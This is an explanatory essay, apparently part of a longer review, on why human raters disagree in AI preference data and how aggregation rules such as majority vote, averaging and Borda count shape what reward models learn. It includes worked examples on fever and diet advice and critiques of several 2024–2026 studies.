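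Developers can make things worse if they misread why raters disagree. Collecting more ratings won't help if half the raters are answering a different question. Adapting a model to each person's preferences makes sense when people want different things, but if a rater always picks the answer on the left, the model would learn a preference that the rater doesn't have. The most dangerous mistake is to treat missing knowledge as a difference in values, because a developer might then accept as a legitimate point of view that a feverish child in a malarial region can wait until the third day for care.

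In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank separate errors, caused by things like carelessness or misunderstood instructions, from legitimate variation, which they think developers should preserve for its own sake. This usefully corrects the habit of discarding all disagreement, but two categories are too few. A rater who has to guess where the family lives because nobody told them hasn't been careless, but the guess isn't worth preserving. The sources of disagreement can also combine, since people from different groups may interpret an ambiguous text in systematically different ways, as *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out.

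### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to sort real disagreements. It examines two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people compared the same pairs of answers. Leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

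The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and labelled the likely causes, often more than one per case. A difference in length between the answers was the most common cause in both datasets (38% and 44%). For example, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift and received one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of cases. Mistakes in an answer, which some raters may have missed or considered unimportant, contributed to 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors.

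They are probably right that careless errors are a minority, but they had to guess the causes of disagreement from the text, without asking the raters. In one case, a user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted an explanation, and raters disagreed over two answers, one more technical than the other. Some may enjoy technical detail. Others may have disagreed because some pictured a physics student and some pictured someone at a party, and they might have agreed if they had known who was asking. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* found that people's choices can change when they are given different beliefs about an agent's abilities. Labelling the Schrödinger case as a matter of taste therefore assumes that the raters pictured the same kind of user.

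In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tried to link disagreement directly to raters' values. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The raters also completed questionnaires about their values, moral judgements and empathy, and gave details such as their education and politics. These traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27%.

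Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation comes from differences between the requests, which no fact about a rater could explain. The low figure therefore doesn't prove that values matter little, but it gives only weak support to the idea that disagreement about harm reflects differences in people's values. One of the strongest predictors of a high rating was experience of online abuse, which might make someone care more about harm or know more about how it happens.

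### Answers from people without an opinion

Much research concerns how to combine raters' conflicting preferences, or how to train a model that respects them all. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first check whether the raters' answers are preferences at all.

Their case starts with survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. They had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When later surveys offered "I don't know" as an option, the results changed a lot.

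Raters can also be somewhere between having an opinion and having none. People often form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, one person scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could reasonably seem balanced or evasive, and the score may have depended on which of the two came to mind first.

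Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for telling these cases apart. A developer can show a rater the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two answers, or ask several questions that should all depend on the same value. A rater with a settled preference should give consistent answers.

They applied the first check to 44 cases in PRISM where a person had rated the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as inattention or confusion about the task, and one as a real but unsettled view. In the clearest case of a non-attitude, a person rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

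These cases prove that non-attitudes occur, but they don't show how common they are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also classified the cases using their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. In one case they classified as a non-attitude, the same person gave scores of 100 and 50 to a chatbot's reply to a user who had thanked it for investment advice. The researchers matched the prompt, the reply and the model but apparently not the earlier conversation, so the person may have given the lower score because the advice was worse.

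Checking whether raters give consistent answers takes little extra work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to identify someone who is guessing, but not to rank good raters, because with 20 repeats, a measured consistency of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

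Asking raters to explain their choices is a less reliable check than it sounds. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then justify the choice on a separate page. In four of the 20 comparisons, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer about how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, was then shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

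The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference, so a developer learns more by repeating the comparison. It doesn't show that participants had no preference when they chose. They could no longer see both answers, and some justified the swapped answer with reasons that fitted their original choice. Some may have noticed the swap and not bothered to object, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. A real rating system would also have stored the original, unaltered choice.

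### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. If that result is right, a large share of safety labels would depend on people whose answers may not mean much.

PluriHarms contains no repeated items, so the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the requests by topic, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and topic:

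inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the topic / expected variance of equally many of the rater's scores chosen at random

The researchers interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. The more consistent half of the raters scored harm 13 points higher on average. To see how this affected labels, they repeatedly drew five raters per request and counted a request as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

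The 18.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%) and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 requests, or 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% comes from. PluriHarms also includes many borderline requests by design. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of the requests from the middle three of 11 levels of harm, where a small shift in scores easily changes the majority.

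A bigger problem is that raters get a worse ratio for using good judgement. A rater who scores purely by topic, giving every request about child safety 95 and every request about money 20, would have a ratio of 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. If every topic contains the same mix of mild and severe requests, a rater who considers only how dangerous each request is would have a ratio of about 1, the value that supposedly indicates no preferences. Someone who gives low scores to the mild requests in an alarming topic will also have a lower average, so the 13-point difference could partly reflect good judgement.

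A rewording test on the same dataset avoids this problem. The researchers found three pairs of requests that seemed to ask for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, both requests asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits by interfering with its boron levels, and one person scored the first 100 and the second 0.

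Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a constructed preference, because the person reacted to the wording. The person may also have lacked relevant knowledge. Boron absorbs neutrons and so slows the reaction, and someone who doesn't know that can judge only by how alarming each sentence sounds. The three pairs fit this explanation, since large differences were much more common for the reactor (24%) and for a question about finding weaknesses in software (22%) than for one about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%). If it is right, the remedy is to give such requests to people who understand them, and excluding the rater would only hide the lack of knowledge.

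Critics could also object that filtering removes people whose views are real but depend on context. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They say that someone who prefers one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They want to separate such people from those who have no preference and those whose answers follow the wording or the order of presentation. They also suggest giving inconsistent ratings less weight instead of deleting them, but say nobody yet knows whether either step produces a better reward model.

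That reply is reasonable, but the inconsistency ratio can't make the distinction it calls for. Suppose a rater judges the fever question on Monday while picturing a family in Oslo, and on Friday while picturing one in Kisumu. The two choices contradict each other, but each is correct for the family the rater had in mind. A filter would remove this rater and keep one who pictures Oslo every time. To find out whether the rater's view is real, a developer should state where the family lives and repeat the question. The answers will become stable if the view depends on context, and keep changing if it is a non-attitude. Until raters are told the location, removing the inconsistent ones may remove the people who best understand that the answer depends on it.

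A rater's judgement might also drift in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people who work under sustained distress, for example because they read disturbing material all day, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If this affected 20% of judgements and made raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer, an even split would become 53% to 47% in its favour. These numbers are illustrative, and the hypothesis has no data from preference raters behind it. The evidence that annotation work can be distressing comes mainly from content moderation. A direct test would check whether each rater's preference for validation grows as they see more distressing material, but only the companies have the records this requires.

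### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Experts should be more likely than the public to have an opinion in their own field. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the answers. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the person described it.

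The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and discussing practice cases. Each then separately scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. A score of 5 was always the best, so on the two harm factors it meant no foreseeable harm. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

The table gives the intraclass correlation for a single rater, Krippendorff's alpha and each psychiatrist's average score.

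| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
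| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight correlations are below 0.40, which is poor by a common convention. Pooling the factors gives a correlation of 0.269, so a developer would have to average the scores of nine such psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which is excellent by the same convention. For boundaries, the developer would need 32 psychiatrists.

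The psychiatrists also disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and marginally more about hallucinations than about suicide. On average, a psychiatrist's score differed from the mean of the three by 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD. This difference is modest on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26), but seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm, where a developer would most like to rely on experts.

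In the interviews, the three psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and usually rated harmless answers well even if they offered little therapeutic help. Rater B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could fail by making someone close the chat and never try again. Rater C, the strictest overall, emphasised culture because an answer that suits one community may be completely wrong for another.

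Because of these outlooks, the raters disagreed sharply about boundaries. Rater C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360. Rater A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

All three raters also described things they could not know about the user. Rater C listed the user's social situation, what they would do next, whom they might consult and how isolated they were. Rater A mentioned age, stage of development and support from others, and added that a reassuring answer might feel helpful now but delay treatment for years. Rater B had to imagine the recipient and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

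### Is the disagreement irreducible?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that better instructions, more raters or further discussion could not resolve this disagreement. They argue that the psychiatrists had already trained together, that each applied a coherent clinical philosophy, and that there is no correct answer for them to find by discussion. They think longer training might produce agreement, but only because the group had talked its members into conforming. They call the result an existence proof and want other panels to repeat the study.

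The low correlations don't establish this, because they count a difference in strictness as disagreement. The version of the intraclass correlation in this study is:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

V_answers is the variance from real differences between answers, V_raters is the variance from some raters giving higher scores than others overall, and V_rest is the remaining variance. If Rater C scores every answer 1.7 points lower than Rater A, V_raters rises and the correlation falls, even though both raters rank the answers in the same order.

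A constant gap can also make alpha negative. If three raters each gave all answers the same score, but that score differed between raters, alpha would be −0.5, even though they never disagreed about which answer was better. Jafari and colleagues interpret the −0.203 for boundaries as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. As evidence, they note that Rater C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that Rater A gave a 4. But Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, so the 96% is almost no evidence for their interpretation.

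In preference judgements, a constant difference in strictness cancels out, because lowering both answers' scores by 1.7 doesn't change the gap between them. But Rater C would have given a 2 to both answers in about 85% of random pairs, so they would mostly have called a tie on boundaries where Rater A might have had a preference. Strictness does matter when a developer uses a fixed threshold. A rule that blocked answers scoring below 3 on boundaries would have blocked at least 92% of them using Rater C's scores and none using Rater A's.

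Differences in strictness explain a large part of the low ICC for boundaries, but agreement would still be poor without them. The paper doesn't report rankings, but its figures allow a rough estimate of that remaining agreement. The three averages give a V_raters of about 0.82, and the counts and averages imply that V_answers and V_rest together come to at least 0.32. With an ICC of 0.087, V_answers is about 0.10, so the correlation without V_raters would be at most 0.10 / 0.32, or about 0.31, and probably between 0.2 and 0.3. The same reasoning gives a correlation below 0.4 for both harm factors.

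The low correlations on the harm factors are less worrying, because most answers scored around 4 or 5, which left little real difference between them for the psychiatrists to agree about. The paper also misreads these scores. It takes Rater C's high averages to mean that Rater C saw the most harm, and presents this as part of a coherent outlook, but on the study's own scale they mean that Rater C saw the least. Rater C probably didn't read the scale backwards, since an average of 4.73 would then mean that Rater C judged nearly every answer close to lethal.

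Some of the disagreement about boundaries seems to come from how the question was written. The rubric reserves a 4 for answers that clearly state the AI's role, which supports Rater C. A 2 is for answers that have no disclaimer and also overstep into diagnosis or treatment. An answer with no disclaimer that sensibly recommends a doctor fits neither description, so each psychiatrist had to choose how to score it. A developer could ask separately whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help when needed. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both almost every time. They might still disagree about whether an AI must always identify itself, but the developer can settle that policy question once instead of using an average of their scores to settle it 360 times.

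The psychiatrists' own accounts also suggest that missing context contributes to their disagreement. If Rater B pictures a lonely teenager and Rater A pictures an adult with a supportive family, they can give different scores even if they agree about what each person needs. Jafari and colleagues call this limitation structural, which is true for a rater who sees one anonymous message. But a researcher could give all three psychiatrists the same description of the user and measure how much closer their scores become. Malaviya and colleagues found that human raters agreed more when everyone had the context and one answer fitted it better.

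No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency. With only one rater per outlook, it also can't separate Rater C's concern for culture from personal strictness. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the raters may have come up with reasons for their scores afterwards. Rater C's account matches the scores on boundaries closely enough to be more than an after-the-fact explanation, but the other accounts are harder to check.

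A constant gap in strictness does not fully explain two findings. The first is that the psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide than about ADHD. A constant gap would have affected both equally, unless high scores for the ADHD answers left less room to differ. The second is that the interviews suggest they would weigh the factors differently when choosing between two answers. Given a cautious but cold reply and a warm but less careful one, Rater A would presumably choose the first and Rater B the second. That could be a real difference in values, which would not cancel out in a comparison. It could also be a factual disagreement about how often a cold reply drives people away, which a study of users could resolve.

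Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review. The second idea is especially useful for oversight, because strong disagreement shows where to look for missing facts. A developer could take the ten most disputed answers back to the same three psychiatrists with a description of the user and two clear questions about boundaries, then repeat the exercise a few weeks later. This would take a few hours of their time and give much better evidence about whether the remaining disagreement is irreducible than another 360 ratings of the same kind.

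## How many judgements become one reward

Raters will still disagree about some answers after a developer has dealt with careless errors, vague questions and missing facts. Their judgements have to be combined into a single training signal, and the aggregation rule used to do this can determine what a model learns, even if every rater has judged correctly.

Suppose 100 people ask how to lose weight, and the chatbot again has to choose between a diet plan and a question about their medical history. (The numbers are new but also invented.) For 90 of them, the plan is better by 1 unit. The other 10 have had an eating disorder, and the plan leaves them 50 units worse off than the question would. The average effect of giving the plan is:

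0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4.1

The chatbot should therefore ask. But if each person votes for the reply that suits them, the plan wins by 90 votes to 10.

If 90 of 100 raters prefer the plan, a majority label records only that the plan is better. A vote of 51 to 49 or 100 to 0 would produce the same label.

A single reward model trained on all 100 votes preserves the margin of the vote. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it predicts a 90% vote for the plan when the plan's reward exceeds the alternative's by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. That gap reflects how many people prefer the plan, but not how much is at stake for each of them.

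Reinforcement learning can then remove even the margin of the vote. Under the training objective described earlier, a reward gap of ln 9 multiplies the model's odds of giving the plan by 9^(1/β), where β is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the odds start out even, the trained model gives the plan 90% of the time when β is 1, matching the vote, but the odds rise to about 3.5 billion to one when β is 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call this kind of narrowing "preference collapse".

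Averaged ratings can record how strongly people feel, but only as far as the scale allows. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 90 might give the plan 5 and the question 4, while the 10 give the plan 1 and the question 5. The plan still wins by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4, or 0.5 points. The question can win only if the gap between each at-risk person's two ratings is more than nine times as large as everyone else's, and here the scale allows at most four times. Averaging also discards the reasons for the scores, which were more informative than the scores in the case of the three psychiatrists.

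### Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what standard preference learning does when people's choices depend on something the reward model doesn't see, which the paper calls hidden context. Hidden context differs from missing deployment context because the rater may know the hidden fact. All 100 people in the diet example know their own medical history, but the reward model doesn't.

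They proved that the reward model then ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda:

BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ p(a, b)

Here n is the number of options, p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, and the sum runs over every option b. An option compared with itself counts as a half. An option's Borda count is therefore how often people prefer it to an option picked at random. By the theorem, option a gets a higher reward than option b exactly when a's Borda count is higher than b's.

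Halpern and colleagues prove that the options that win more often must have the higher rewards. When training reaches its best fit, each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate, and raising an option's reward raises its predicted win rate.

With only two options, the Borda winner is the majority's choice. With three or more, the choice of rule can matter a lot. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. The options could be answers to the fever question: advice to stay at home (A), advice to go to a clinic (B), or a question about the child's age (C).

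| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same ballots produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. In elections, the Borda rule usually gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20, although only six people put C first. Instant runoff eliminates C for having the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head results. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the rule drops the narrowest of these wins, A's over B, and B comes first.

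If a developer reduced each pair to a majority label before training, every option would have one win and one loss, and a reward model would score all three the same. Halpern and colleagues note that majority labels change the Borda count into the Copeland voting rule, which counts how many pairs each option wins.

The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That seems sensible for advice to strangers, though critics complain that it rewards blandness.

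The winner can also depend on which other answers are in the comparison, which is harder to defend. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the stay-at-home answer to the clinic answer. The developer then adds a clumsy paraphrase of the clinic answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. The stay-at-home answer still beats both versions 60% of the time. But the original clinic answer beats the stay-at-home answer 40% of the time and its own paraphrase 100% of the time, an average of 70%, so it now comes first even though no rater has changed their mind.

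Language models often produce near-duplicate answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but it needs a definition of "close". Similarity of text can be a poor measure, because two answers that differ only in the dose of a medicine are nearly identical as text.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models have to generalise from a few comparisons per prompt, and this can cause worse failures. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model, which adds up weighted features of an answer, can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. Borda is therefore an idealised description of what a real reward model learns.

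### What votes cannot reveal

Suppose the ten people at risk would lose 5 units instead of 50. The vote would still be 90 to 10, but the plan would now be better on average by 0.4 units (0.9 − 0.5). Nobody who sees only the votes can tell these two situations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

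Preference learning still ranks options by average benefit if hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to the value of every option, as a rater's passing moods might. It goes wrong when the hidden fact matters much more for one answer than for another. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most users slightly, but the students who need the grant lose a lot.

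The diet example is harsh in assuming that people vote reliably even when they have little at stake. If each unit at stake instead added 0.1 to the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, the 90 would choose the plan only 52.5% of the time, and the 10 would choose it less than 1% of the time. The plan would get 47% of the votes and lose. Noise can therefore carry information about how much people care, but it's an unreliable safeguard, because the plan wins again once each unit adds more than about 0.22.

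Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used noisy voters like these to calculate how much average benefit a training method can lose in the worst case. They measured benefit from 0 to 1 and took the ratio of the best achievable average to the method's average. This worst-case ratio depends on how reliably people choose what is better for them, measured by s, the Bradley–Terry gap between a benefit of 1 and a benefit of 0. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about s/2. If s is 10, even the best method might achieve only about a fifth of the best achievable average.

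The worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad as this limit when s is large, and it can be far worse when the model also has to stay close to its starting point. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the s/2 limit. It uses no reward and trains the model to win as many comparisons as possible against any rival. This guarantee covers only the worst case, so the method isn't always better than RLHF. In the original diet example, it would also give everyone the plan, since the plan wins 90% of the votes.

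### One rater who knows the odds

Now a single rater replaces the 100 voters. The rater knows nothing about any individual user, only that about a tenth of the people who ask this have had an eating disorder and that a diet plan could seriously harm them. This rater weighs a small gain for 90 people against a large loss for 10 and chooses the question.

The rater doesn't need an accurate figure, because the question is better whenever more than one user in 51 (about 2%) is at risk. A rater who estimated the risk at 5%, half the true figure, would still choose correctly.

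This rater knows less about each user than the voters know about themselves, but makes a better decision for the group. Missing individual context therefore does less damage when raters know how common each situation is. For example, a developer could tell raters what share of users are under 18 or live where malaria is common. This wouldn't reveal anyone's medical history, so it avoids much of the privacy problem of showing raters individual profiles.

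The instructions have to elicit the right kind of judgement, though. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people's preferences about their own welfare from their all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social concerns. The InstructGPT rule of thumb, which is to choose the answer you would rather receive, elicits the first kind. A rater who has never had an eating disorder could follow it faithfully and choose the plan. For oversight, it would be better to ask raters which answer they would want everyone who types this question to receive.

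### Experiments with real disagreement

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for widely accepted answers that aggregation would discard. They used 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work in Malaysia, each with three answers from language models. For each prompt, three of the 20 Malaysian participants judged every answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason. They could accept any number of answers. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers won a majority, so keeping only the top answer would have discarded at least one that most of the judges accepted.

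Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, at least two answers would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure therefore shows that participants accepted answers readily, but it does not show that the discarded answers reflected a shared point of view.

Chua and colleagues also report that one of the three answer positions won 57 prompts when only the top answer counted, although all three had majority support about equally often (on 79, 80 and 73 prompts). But answers tied for first place on 44 prompts, so this result depends heavily on how the researchers broke ties.

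The written reasons are better evidence. One prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three judges accepted practical advice about corporate norms, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between those norms and national identity. If the judges had been forced to choose one answer, the data would not have shown that both were acceptable. Chua and colleagues are right that a forced choice always produces a winner, whether or not raters think the other answer is worse. However, they didn't train a reward model, and one trained on every acceptance could score both answers highly.

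For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers on five qualities, for 27,375 ratings in all. The prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a language model without safety filtering. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed 85% of the time.

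The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version using direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers. The table shows the average change in toxicity after training, where a more negative number means a larger reduction.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
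| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them all. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful safety signal. But averaging also removes disagreement, so the benefit may have come from information about how toxic an answer seemed, which an average partly preserves. Reducing the five-point scale to two options weakened the effect from −0.242 to −0.198, which fits this explanation.

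The models trained on full agreement may have done poorly simply because they had far less training data, as only about 15% of answers qualified. The experiment also used a single AI judge to rate every model's toxicity. That judge agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its ratings can't show whether a model served people who disagree about what is toxic.

Majority labels can also make a model too confident. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports this for a hate speech classifier on posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, and hypothesises that reward models may have the same problem.

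Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could tell pairs of answers that had divided raters from pairs on which raters agreed. Given one pair of each kind, their standard reward models identified the pair that had divided raters 44–49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's made no real difference, so keeping every label doesn't help much if the model can output only one number.

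AI judges had a similar problem. In one of the two datasets, an AI judge declared a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues found six ambiguous prompts in a popular test of chatbots where one model had replied with a clarifying question, and that model lost on five of them.

### Ways to keep more information

The cheapest improvement is to store and publish each rater's labels. Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend this and point to HelpSteer2, which at first included only average scores and later added individual ones. With individual labels, anyone can try a different aggregation rule without paying for new ratings.

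Recording which judgements came from the same person also helps. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater isn't enough to distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) conclude that a single model does best by maximising the average reward across types of user, which requires extra information about raters.

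Another option is to learn a distribution of rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that give each answer a range of possible rewards and the probability of each reward. A developer can then score an answer by, for example, the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of the average.

They tested this on data from Anthropic in which some raters had been asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward model's training data didn't show which instruction a rater had followed. They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies to check how often the reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. This happened 25% of the time with a standard reward model. With the better of their two versions, it happened 32% of the time using average rewards, but only 13% using the bottom 1%. Accuracy in predicting which answers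 people found more helpful was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

That is a good trade, although the researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them. Zhang and colleagues' versions, which also predict a distribution, identified divided pairs 58–65% of the time, so they miss a lot of disagreement. No such model can learn from votes alone whether the ten people in the diet example would lose 5 units or 50. A cautious score might lead the chatbot to ask its question in both cases, which would be right only if they would lose 50.

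Conitzer and colleagues propose making the voting rule explicit. Several people would rank the same answers, a published rule would combine their rankings into one, and the reward model would learn from the result. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer. The developer would then simulate the ratings of a representative population and combine them.

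An explicit rule is easier to criticise and change than one buried in a training formula, but it won't be perfect. Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s, concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two, then one person's ranking always decides the result.

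Raters can also manipulate a rule. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If the rater honestly reports 3, the average is 5, but reporting 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to what the rater wants. The median prevents this because it stays at 6 either way. In the diet example, however, the median user gains 1 unit from the plan, so the median would ignore the harm. A rule that responds to severe harm to a few people also lets a few people change the result by exaggerating.

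A developer can also give different users different answers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes how to learn a small set of reward functions that split between two answers in the same proportions as the raters. In the diet example, 90% of the reward functions would score the plan higher and 10% would score the question higher.

This preserves the disagreement, but the benefit depends on who gets which answer. If the chatbot picks a reward function at random for each user, 90% of the people at risk still get the plan, and the average effect is 0.9 × (−4.1), or about −3.7. If it could ask the question only of the ten who need it, the average would be +0.9. But it would need their medical history to do that, and the question was meant to obtain that history. Halpern and colleagues mention that personalisation can also narrow the information people see and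 reinforce what they already believe.

### Someone has to choose the rule

The main objection to all these proposals is that a deployed model still has to act. It must either give the diet plan or ask, and even a careful record of the vote doesn't determine which it should do. Xu, Santosh and Plank accept this and compare the situation to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority and publishes the dissenting opinions alongside it.

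The reply is correct, but it applies equally to current practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every method of learning from preferences implicitly contains a rule for collective decisions. A developer who trains an ordinary reward model has chosen something close to the Borda count, probably without discussing it. Developers who don't choose a rule explicitly will, in practice, use one that nobody has examined.

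*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should set a non-negotiable minimum before they combine any preferences, and accepts that this would overrule many things people want. For the diet question, the minimum might be that a small convenience for most users can't justify serious harm to a few. That seems a better starting point than a vote, but somebody still has to write the minimum and decide which harms count as serious.

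Developers can use different rules for different kinds of judgement. An average works well enough for tone and length, where a mistake does little harm. For possible serious harm, one credible warning could be enough to send an answer to a specialist, however the other raters voted. If five raters each wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, independently of each other, about one harmless answer in ten would need a second look. That would take a lot of specialist time, though much less than having a specialist read everything. The rule would still work only if at least one rater could recognise the danger.

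## Local and cultural knowledge

A rater in Oslo who approves advice to wait out a fever for three days may not know that this is dangerous in Kisumu. The rater lacks local knowledge, which covers facts about a place such as its language, laws, services, current events and coded insults. Raters may also not share local values, which are people's views there about what is acceptable. An outsider can look up facts and can learn from opinion surveys what most people in a country disapprove of. But reading a survey doesn't make anyone share that disapproval, or settle whether a model should respect it.

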